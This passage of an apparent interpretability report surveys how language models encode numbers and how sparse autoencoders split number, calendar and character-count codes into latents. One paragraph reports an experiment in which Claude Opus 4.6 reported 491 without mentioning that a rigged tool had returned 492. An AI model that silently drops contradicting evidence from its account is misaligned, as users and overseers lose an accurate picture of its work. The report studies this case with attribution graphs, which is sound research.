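A model could also have a separate circle for each decimal place, so that 36 is a 3 at 108° on the tens circle and a 6 at 216° on the units circle. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, got this idea from the errors of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, its error rate was 6% if they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared plain magnitudes, pairs that differed only in the units should have been much harder than the others.

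Their circular probe learns two directions, $\mathbf{P}$, that map an activation $\mathbf{h}$ to a point on a circle. For the digit $x_i$ in base $b$, it minimises

$$\left\|\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h} - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{b}\right)\right\|^2$$

They trained such probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, always at the last token of the number. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all layers from layer 3 on. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number, with 2,000 positions 0.18° apart, was right less than 1% of the time. Both models have digit circles, although Llama 3's tokenizer keeps numbers up to 999 as single tokens and Mistral's splits them into digits, so tokenization alone does not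 explain the circles. Probes trained on numerals also correctly decoded 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty" at layer 14 of Llama's 32, which suggests that the middle layers use a similar code for both spellings.

The causal evidence is weaker. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and reversed one digit's coordinates in layer 3. This turns the angle by 180° and should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, which for the tens digit changes 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the expected number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and its answer was close or exact in about half of cases. An intervention along a linear direction succeeded in less than 1% of cases. To get these results, they had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The digit circles affect the output,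 but the model probably has other copies of the number or has already passed it on to later tokens by layer 3.

The helix and the digit code may be two descriptions of the same activations. On the helix's period-100 circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 lie between 108° and 140.4°. A probe for the tens digit can turn every angle back by 16.2°, the average contribution of the units, which leaves each number closest to its correct tens digit. The probe would therefore succeed on a helix, which has no tens circle. The intervention also gives the same result in both codes, because turning the period-100 circle by 180° adds 50, as does adding 5 to the tens digit of 36. The codes differ at 39 and 40, which are only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle but a full step of 36° apart on a tens circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for the smooth version in layer 0 of GPT-J. When they fitted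 a period-100 helix without the numbers ending in 3, the activation for 93 fell between those for 89 and 95. The question is open for Llama and Mistral.

### Reading numbers across models and layers

If many models represent numbers with sine waves, a probe built from sine waves should be able to read the numbers from their embeddings. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models all have one token for every number up to 999. Because each model has only one embedding per number, the probe was tested on numbers it had not seen in training. It was almost always right, and did better than probes that predict the number or its logarithm from a weighted sum. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero,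 so the pattern came from the embeddings rather than the probe.

The linear probe fails because 0 and 9 are neighbours on a circle of ten digits, but a weighted sum that equals the digit has to put them at opposite ends. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports a circular arrangement of digits in deeper layers, where linear probes did poorly and other probes read the model's answer with high accuracy. But a linear classifier with a separate score for each digit can read a circle perfectly, as the dot products in the circle code for 67 showed. Whether researchers find that numbers "are not linear" therefore depends on which kind of linear probe they use.

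In the same year, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method from embeddings to every layer. Their probe multiplies an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a learned matrix to get values $z_j$, usually 100 of them, and gives each candidate number $n$ the score

$$s(n) = \sum_j z_j\,A_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)$$

The probe learns the height $A_j$, shift $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of each wave, and outputs the number with the highest score. It was tested on six models from the Llama, Phi and OLMo families, using numbers in ordinary sentences about dates, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. For numbers held out of training, accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases, and the failures were largely in the first and last layers. A probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when that layer was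 an intermediate one. The middle layers therefore share one code for numbers, most of which is concentrated in a few components, while the first and last layers spread it across many.

The type of text affected how well the probes worked more than the layer did. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found and the digit circles that Levy and Geva found, since those results came from bare numbers and sums.

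When Llama splits a number like 1867 into "186" and "7", the activation at the last token holds both parts. Štefánik and colleagues replaced the numbers in BBC texts with numbers of two to six tokens and tried to read the earlier tokens from the activation at the last one. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they recovered the token immediately before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A probe at the "7" of 1867 could therefore read "186" as well, and the activation there represents the year as two superimposed number codes. A general-purpose method for reading activations recovered earlier number tokens at most about half the time, so a failure to find a number may be due to the method used.

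These waves also affect what the models output. When a model was about to give a wrong product or quotient, Štefánik and colleagues mixed its activation with an artificial one that their probe read as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division, which shows that later layers can use a number written in this form. It is not a practical way to improve arithmetic, because they had to know the answer in advance and chose the best mixing strength for each layer. In Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues changed the embeddings of the four numbers that their probe misread (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

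The word "universal" in the later paper's title is a little too strong. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B, hardly show the waves, and their probe read them poorly. The model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without this pattern in its embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their survey does not explain the exception.

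### A compressed scale of size

Periodic components carry little information about how large a number is. To study how models represent magnitude, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used a method from research on human perception. The smallest difference people notice between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities, as though people placed them on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged each number's activations over five sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. The main tests used the second half of the 32 layers (16 to 31) in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

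In all of these layers, logarithmic distances matched the activations better than linear ones. For Llama, the logarithmic model reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.88 in the best layers, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear model. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern with a weaker fit, and so did Llama 3 before instruction tuning, which means the scale arises in pretraining. Cacioli suggests that the scale comes from the training text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number $n$ fell roughly as $1/n^{0.77}$, and theories of efficient coding predict a logarithmic scale for quantities with this distribution. The experiment did not vary the training text, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

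Cacioli also compared size with digit structure. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits for 8 to 15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but subordinate. This comparison does not test the digit circles, because the number of digits separates 9 from 10 and 99 from 100 but not 36 from 37, which a digit circle would separate. The test numbers could not have revealed a period of 10 either, because 15 is the only one of the 17 from 10 up that does not end in 0. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure if the three models of distance (linear, logarithmic and power-law) fitted poorly. They fitted well, so the search was not run.

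Size can therefore account for most of the variance in a code, even if identifying a number still depends on the code's smaller components. The table shows this for 36 and two other numbers.

| Code | 36 | Change from 36 to 37 | Change from 36 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 36 on the line; 0°, 72°, 216° and 129.6° on the circles | 1 on the line; turns of 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6° | 10 on the line; a turn of 36° on the longest circle only |
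| One circle per digit | tens at 108°, units at 216° | units turn by 36° | tens turn by 36° |
| Logarithmic scale | 3.58 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

On the logarithmic scale, 36 and 37 are almost at the same point. The circles with short periods separate them clearly but do not separate 36 from 46. These findings are compatible if the activation contains both a scale of size and periodic components. The results still disagree on the shape of the size scale. Kantamneni and Tegmark found an almost straight line for the numbers 0 to 99 in an early layer of GPT-J, while Cacioli found strong compression for 1 to 1,000 in later layers of other models. No experiment has yet compared linear and logarithmic scales in the same model, layer and range.

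Evidence that models use the size scale is limited. Cacioli shifted activations along a direction for log-magnitude while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as shifting along a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than that of a random direction. The log-magnitude direction is uncertain, because many directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions fit 26 numbers perfectly. Later layers may also use size in a way that one linear direction does not capture.

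### Why periodic structure is so common

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that shared peaks at 2, 5 and 10 do not imply that models have learned the same code. They found these peaks in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings such as GloVe, and even in a plain list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in text. The list probably has peaks because writers favour round numbers, but it contains no representation of a last digit that a model could use.

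A peak at period 10 means only that the averages differ. Sort the embeddings of $N$ numbers into $T$ groups by their remainder after division by $T$, so that for $T = 10$ each group shares a last digit. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average of all numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that the total Fourier power at period $T$ and its fractions, $\Phi_T$, satisfies

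$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_r - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$$

If the power is zero, all groups have the same average and a linear classifier cannot separate them by their averages. But strong power does not guarantee that the classifier can separate them, because the numbers within a group may be spread so widely that the groups overlap.

Their proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate, in which the last digit and the rest of the number have separate weights:

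$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

When $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the number 36 is at 30.09, 46 is at 30.12 and 37 is at 35.09. All numbers up to 999 that end in 6 lie between 30 and 33, and a linear classifier can easily identify them. If $B$ is 31 instead, 36 is at 123, 46 is at 154 and 41 is at 129. Numbers with different last digits are then mixed along the whole line, and the classifier does hardly better than guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on $A$.

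The same thing happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on 10 billion tokens of web text and measured how well a linear classifier could read remainders from the number embeddings. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. For the last digit, a transformer with about 300 million parameters reached 85, which means that the classifier was right for about 87% of the numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, had even stronger power at period 10, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised κ to 39. Training the transformer with AdamW instead of Muon lowered its κ to 72.

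They changed the training data in various ways and retrained the transformer each time to find out what in the text makes the last digit readable.

| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Numbers cannot influence one another | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
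| Numbers replaced by sequences from other texts | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random by its frequency | chance |

The Fourier peaks remained after all of these changes. The frequencies of numbers are enough to produce them, but the last digit is readable only if the model learns which numbers occur with which words and other numbers. The model learned the remainders that decimal notation makes useful. Even with the original text, κ was only 35 for remainders after division by 4 and near zero for division by 3, 7 or 9.

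Fu and colleagues isolated the separate influence of the tokenizer by training transformers only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the sum within a token often exceeded 999 and wrapped around. Each output token was therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, the models learned to encode remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, which could be read out almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted in one token, nothing wrapped around and the accuracy of reading out these remainders stayed near chance. The Fourier pattern then depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point. Training on addition in base 15 instead produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

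In pretrained models of 124 million to 671 billion parameters, a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 can be read almost perfectly from its embedding, so the peaks in those models reflect more than word frequencies. Because these measurements cover only embeddings, the accuracy of the sinusoidal probes and the effect of inserting the helix into GPT-J are better evidence for the middle layers.

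### A number as a combination of components

When GPT-J gave a wrong number in an addition, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so the last digit was usually right. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model had failed to carry a 1, but answers 10 too low were no more common in problems that required carrying. Errors like these can occur when a model stores a number as separate components, because one component can fail while the others remain correct. If the model stored 36 as one unit, there would be no particular reason for it to confuse 36 with 46 more often than with 37.

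In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit it gave had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. This is consistent with the model tracking a period of 2 more reliably than a period of 10. The effect was weaker in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, although those two solved far fewer problems. Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, so the pattern could also come from how Qwen multiplies rather than how it stores numbers.

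All of the codes described here represent a number by combining simple components. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, 36 shares its position on the circle of period 10 with nine others and its evenness with 49, and its position on a scale of size is close to those of 35 and 37. The descriptions "even number", "ends in 6" and "between 30 and 40" each fit other numbers too, but the last two together identify 36. In this report's terms, the number is distributed over several dimensions of the residual stream. None of these experiments searched for an additional direction that responds only to 36, and the part of the activation that the helix does not explain could contain one.

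## How sparse autoencoders cut number codes into latents

Each latent in an SAE is one fixed direction with a strength that cannot go below zero. If a model encodes 36 as a position on several circles and a scale of size, the SAE has to rebuild that position from these latents. As a value moves round a circle, the activation keeps changing direction, so the SAE must either change the mix of a few latents or switch from one latent to the next. A curve or surface in activation space along which a graded property varies is called a feature manifold. Covering a manifold with several latents is a form of feature splitting, and the amount of splitting depends on how the training loss penalises active latents.

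### Covering a circle

Take the simplest manifold, a circle of radius 1 on which every angle $\theta$ is equally likely, so that the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Suppose the SAE has $N$ evenly spaced latents and may use only one at a time. It does best with the closest one. If the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and that latent is $\delta$, the best strength is $\cos\delta$, and the part left over has length $\sin\delta$. Since $\delta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-\pi/N$ and $\pi/N$, the average squared error is

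$$E_N = \frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N}\sin^2\delta\; d\delta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

With ten latents, the error is 0.5 − 0.4677, or about 0.032. The squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ is always 1, so about 3.2% of it remains unexplained. With a hundred latents, about 0.03% remains. For large $N$, the error is close to $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so ten times as many latents reduce it about a hundredfold.

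An SAE can also rebuild the circle exactly with four latents, along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), if two can be active at once. For example, it rebuilds the point (0.8, 0.6) with the (1, 0) latent at strength 0.8 and the (0, 1) latent at strength 0.6. It needs four latents rather than two only because strengths cannot be negative.

An SAE's loss includes a sparsity penalty as well as the error, so four latents with no error can have a higher loss than a hundred with a small one. The penalty is usually $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. That sum is the length of a path from the origin to $\mathbf{x}$ made of steps along the latents' directions. The straight line to (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, while the path along the axes has length 1.4. With more directions, the path can be closer to the straight line, which lowers the penalty. The table gives the averages over the whole circle,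 without accounting for the penalty slightly shrinking every strength.

| Latents | Active at a time | Squared length unexplained | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, along the axes | 2 | 0 | $4/\pi$ = 1.273 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2% | 0.984 |
| 10 | 2 neighbours | 0 | 1.034 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 2 neighbours | 0 | 1.0003 |

The loss for four latents is $1.273\lambda$. For ten latents with one active it is $0.032 + 0.984\lambda$, which is lower than for four once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11. For a hundred latents with one active, that threshold is 0.0012. If two neighbouring latents may be active, their strengths sum on average to $(N/\pi)\tan(\pi/N)$, which falls towards 1 as the number of latents $N$ grows. Ten latents then have a lower loss than four at any positive $\lambda$, and a hundred have a lower loss than ten, even though four already reconstruct the input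 perfectly.

There is less reason to split the circle among more latents in other kinds of SAE. A penalty that counts active latents equals $2\lambda$ for any exact solution with two active, so adding latents doesn't help unless it lets the SAE use only one at a time. A top-k SAE that can use two active latents for the circle would also gain nothing from having more than four latents to choose from. However, a real SAE has to share its $k$ active latents among everything in the activation, so covering the circle with one leaves another free for something else.

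The four latents along the axes each fire on half the circle and have no obvious name, but each of the hundred latents fires on a narrow arc, so a labelling model could reasonably call one of them "67". That latent might pass every latent-level test for a single-feature representation, even though the model has one circle and no separate feature for 67.

### Circles for days, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used this splitting to find circles. They argue that if two latents spanned a two-dimensional feature, both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many latents in the same plane, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. In the example above, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.81 when there are ten of them,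 compared with 0 for the four along the axes.

Researchers grouped latents whose decoder directions were similar. For each group, they ran the SAE on text, set all latents outside the group to zero, and examined the activations reconstructed from the group. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this produced rings for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. They also trained SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B and found rings for days and months. The first principal component of a group was usually overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle.

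Engels and colleagues wanted to rule out that a ring was just a sum of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Separate directions for dog breeds would be reducible, because a dog has only one breed. They identified the calendar rings by eye, in the projections that showed them most clearly, but the rings also ranked among the least reducible of all the groups in GPT-2 on two automatic scores based on this definition.

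The rings show that the latents for months, taken together, preserve the months' order. An ordinary list of latents and labels loses this information, because the labels "March" and "April" don't show that the two directions are neighbours.

It is less certain whether models calculate with these rings. Engels and colleagues report evidence from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the rings to add days or months. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents these numbers with separate circles. Both accounts could be right if the month ring supplies the input and the number code does the addition. In that case, the ring would not be the basic unit of the calculation.

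### A curve for counting characters

There are only twelve months, so an SAE could give each its own latent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a quantity with many more values, the number of characters already in the current line of text. A model needs this count to decide when to start a new line in text with lines of a fixed width. The paper examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

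Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million latents tracked the character count. Each fired over a range of counts, and these ranges overlapped and widened as the count rose. Two or three latents were active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks where the curve passed a latent's direction.

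This is close to the case of ten latents with two active neighbours. Each latent marks a point in the range of counts, and the strengths of the active ones show how far the count lies between two points, so the labels alone can mislead. At the end of one test prompt, two latents were active that seemed to fire for counts of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. These ranges overlap from 45 to 55, but the true count was 42. The ranges only roughly summarise smooth curves, and the model's own count is also inexact, since classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read it were typically off by about 5.

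The curve affects what the model writes. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the average position for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. A straight line would make the count easier to read, and a linear probe does predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activation vectors for high counts were very long. A code with 150 separate directions would use far more dimensions than it needs.

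The curve also makes comparison easy. To detect the end of a line, an attention head rotates the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, offset by a few characters. Describing the same operation with latents takes many pairings, such as "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with "the current count is 35–50". Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax" on explanations built from latents. They could avoid it here because they already knew which quantity to look for.

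Automatic labels add another difficulty because they often miss a latent's role in counting. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found this when it repeated the analysis on models with public weights, where SAE latents also had hill-shaped responses that recover the position in the line. A labelling model can easily miss this role because nothing in a marked word shows that it ends, for example, 42 characters into a line.

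These latents are in early layers and encode a quantity the model calculates, so they are indirect evidence about how middle layers represent a number such as 1867. But they show that several latents, each covering a limited range, can be parts of one continuous code.

### Latents for addition

Researchers at Anthropic found latents for both approximate ranges and exact last digits when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of MLP blocks from their input, so that its latents describe steps in a calculation. One set of latents computed the approximate sum. A latent for adding something near 57 fed one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed one for a sum near 92. Another set computed the last digit. Latents for a number ending in 9 fed one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending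 in 9, which fed one for a sum ending in 5.

Neither result identifies the sum alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix can be read the same way, as an imprecise size and an exact last digit. The calculation for the circle suggests why an SAE or transcoder would divide such a code like this. The ten possible last digits lie exactly 36° apart on a circle of period 10, so ten latents, with only one active at a time, can cover them without error. A scale of size has no such natural divisions, and latents that cover overlapping ranges are enough for a rough estimate.

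The latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also fired outside sums, for example in a list of scientific references. One entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The publication year equals the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate latents represent separate parts of the number.

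Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found latents for ranges of numbers in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One influential transcoder latent in layer 8 mainly promoted endings above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and it promoted endings from just above 10 to about 30. Goodfire also reports latents for odd and even numbers. The team took the latents from a single sentence and picked the clearest by hand, so they are examples of what a transcoder can learn and may not be typical of number latents.

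*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more recent case with longer numbers, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. To find out why, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to the answer. Latents for "ends in 91" were already active while the model processed the problem, and a latent for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. The answer the model had computed in advance contributed more to its response than the tool's output did.

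The latents were specific enough to explain this error, since 491 and 492 differ only in the last digit. They would not distinguish 491 from 391, so some other part of the activation must represent the 4. The evidence comes from one transcript and the graph gives estimates, but this is an unusually clear example of latents that track part of a number in a large, recent model.

Frequency probably explains why an SAE learns a latent for "ends in 91" instead of one for 491, which would identify the number by itself. A particular three-digit number is rare in text, so a latent reserved for it would seldom lower the loss. Ten of the numbers from 0 to 999 end in 91, so if they are equally common, a latent for the ending is useful ten times as often. Very common numbers, such as recent years, are more likely to get their own latents, and larger SAEs have room for more of these single-number latents.

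### Value, format or topic: three latents in GPT-2

People browsing latents can easily take number latents for representations of particular numbers. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one GPT-2 latent mentions numbers or entities "associated with the term 'Six.'" The latent's page also lists the tokens it makes more likely to come next, beginning with "teen", "Hundred", "een" and "Thousand", followed by words such as "Mile" and "Seasons". This list comes from the latent's decoder direction, so it does not show where the latent fires.

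The latent promotes "teen" and "Hundred", which naturally follow the word "Six" but change the value to 16 or 600. Many of the promoted words are capitalised, and another label on the page mentions numbers in the names of places and events. The latent therefore appears to track the word "Six", mostly in names and titles, rather than the value 6. Checking whether it also fires on "6", "six" and "VI" would test this. The latent is active on 0.058% of tokens, or about one in 1,700, which is probably more often than "Six" occurs in English text, so it may fire on other words too.

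A latent at the input to layer 9 has the label "phone number formats" on Neuronpedia. A second labelling model described it as numerical codes or identifiers, particularly those with colons. The latent promotes the digits 6, 7, 8 and 9 by similar amounts. It therefore carries information about format, namely that the text contains a code and the next token is probably a digit. It carries little information about which digit comes next, and there is no sign that it distinguishes one phone number from another.

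Neuronpedia lists a latent for "numerical data and counts" at the input to layer 6. The words it promotes most are "totaling" and "apiece", with "respectively" and "each" also high on the list. These words often follow a quantity, whatever its size. The latent represents a topic, or perhaps the grammatical role of a number in a sentence.

| Latent | Share of tokens on which it fires | Strongly promoted tokens | What it appears to carry |
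|---|---|---|---|
| "Six" | 0.058% | teen, Hundred, Thousand | a word |
| Phone-number formats | 0.364% | 7, 8, 9, 6 | a format |
| Quantities in general | 0.721% | totaling, apiece, respectively | a topic |

An explanation of "6 apples each" that listed the "quantities" latent first would be correct but would not give the number. None of the three latents identifies a value, but three examples from a small 2019 model cannot rule out latents that do. Each of these SAEs has thousands of other latents, and some may respond to individual numbers, particularly because GPT-2's tokenizer gives many common numbers their own token.

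### When splitting is unavoidable

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that splitting follows from the design of standard SAEs. Suppose a feature fills a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the SAE may use at most $k$ latents on it for any one input. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough to rebuild every value exactly. If $k$ is smaller, the number of latents $N$ needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for every value satisfies

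$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the activation and $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1 and halving the permitted error doubles the bound. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the largest error is $\sin(\pi/N)$. For a feature with six dimensions and one active latent, the exponent is 5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. With two active latents it is multiplied by 4, and with six active latents there is no need to split at all. The proof allows negative strengths. An ordinary SAE does not, which is why it needs four latents rather than two for an exact circle.

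The bound requires the feature to contain every direction within some patch of its subspace. A full circle meets this condition, but the numbers from 0 to 99 do not, because they are a hundred separate points. A hundred latents can rebuild them exactly with one active at a time. The counting curve does not meet the condition either, because it is too thin to fill a patch of its six-dimensional subspace. With one active latent, halving the error on such a curve takes only about twice as many latents. Number codes may therefore split into far fewer latents than the exponent for their full dimension implies.

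Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a penalty on the sum of strengths makes extra latents worthwhile even when a complete set of axes is available. Their loss counts half the squared error. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the activation is (0.8, 0.6), the best strengths on the two axes are 0.7 and 0.5, because the penalty lowers each by 0.1. This leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1), whose dot product with a diagonal latent, (0.71, 0.71), is 0.14. Since this is more than $\lambda$, a small activation of the diagonal latent reduces the error term by more than it adds to the penalty. They show that when values are spread evenly over a sphere in two or more dimensions, adding any direction in the subspace other than the axes lowers the average loss, as long as $\lambda$ is not too large.

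This proof assumes that the SAE finds the best strengths for each input, while a real encoder estimates them in one step. The proof also does not cover top-k SAEs, although the bound on $N$ applies to them, but only if the SAE uses fewer latents for the feature than the feature has dimensions. An SAE with 100 active latents per token could use six for a number, but that would leave fewer for the rest of the text.

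Dalili and Mahdavi trained top-k SAEs on artificial activations with known subspaces and counted how many latents made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction. When they halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for four-dimensional ones. They found milder redundancy in published SAEs for language models. There, they grouped similar decoder directions and compared the number of latents in each group with the number of dimensions that explained most of the group's variation. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B.

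### Grouping latents into subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to make a group of latents the basic unit. Their subspace-aware SAE (SASA) arranges the decoder directions in small groups. For each activation, the encoder computes a vector of strengths for every group, keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. Within an active group, strengths may be positive or negative, and there is no penalty for using several at once. A group can therefore represent any point in its subspace without splitting the subspace. A separate penalty discourages the use of more dimensions than a group needs.

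The SASA, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison also had 24,576 directions in total, with about 120 active per token. The table shows the best result of any ordinary SAE for each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept when reconstructions replace activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
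| Absorption, families such as weekdays or numbers (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| How well a label predicts where the unit fires | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The third measure is the most relevant to whether an explanation can identify a number. For each family, a classifier learned to name the member from the strengths of either one group or up to six ordinary latents. It did much better with the six strengths from one group than with the ordinary latents. Part of this advantage may come from selecting units by how well they detect the whole family, which could have passed over latents for single members. The score is also an average over ten families, so it does not show how much of the gain applies to numbers. The absorption measure also helps SASA, because it counts a whole group as one unit but each ordinary latent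 separately.

Grouping made the code for months less scattered. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, 77 latents in Engels and colleagues' SAE responded to month names. The 12 most important made up only 28% of the total activation, so the SAE had not learned one latent for each month. In a SASA, eight groups responded to month names, and the top two made up 67% of the total. The average positions of the twelve months within the main group formed a complete ring in calendar order.

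Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the group affects Mistral's output. Removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability that the model would name a month where one was due from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding a vector from that subspace on prompts where months were unlikely raised the probability from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. Random vectors and vectors from the weekday group had little effect. Because these figures cover all months together, they show that the group controls whether the model names a month, but they don't show whether it controls which one.

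The lower score for labels reflects a real loss of information. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region of the subspace. The label "expressions of time" would fit the group, but the group's overall strength would not distinguish March from 1867. The six separate strengths might distinguish them if a reader had a map of where each month and year lies within the group. Dalili and Mahdavi relied largely on manual inspection to interpret these positions.

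## Single neurons and latents for well-known names

A model can build 36 from "ends in 6" and a rough size because numbers share a notation and an order. Names have no such system. A model can't work out Barack Obama's job or birthplace from the letters of his name, so it has to learn each famous person separately. If any items have their own unit, well-known names should be among them. The strongest evidence that some do comes from Yona and colleagues, who searched for entity cells, which are MLP neurons that respond to one named entity across varied prompts and spellings.

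### Finding a candidate cell

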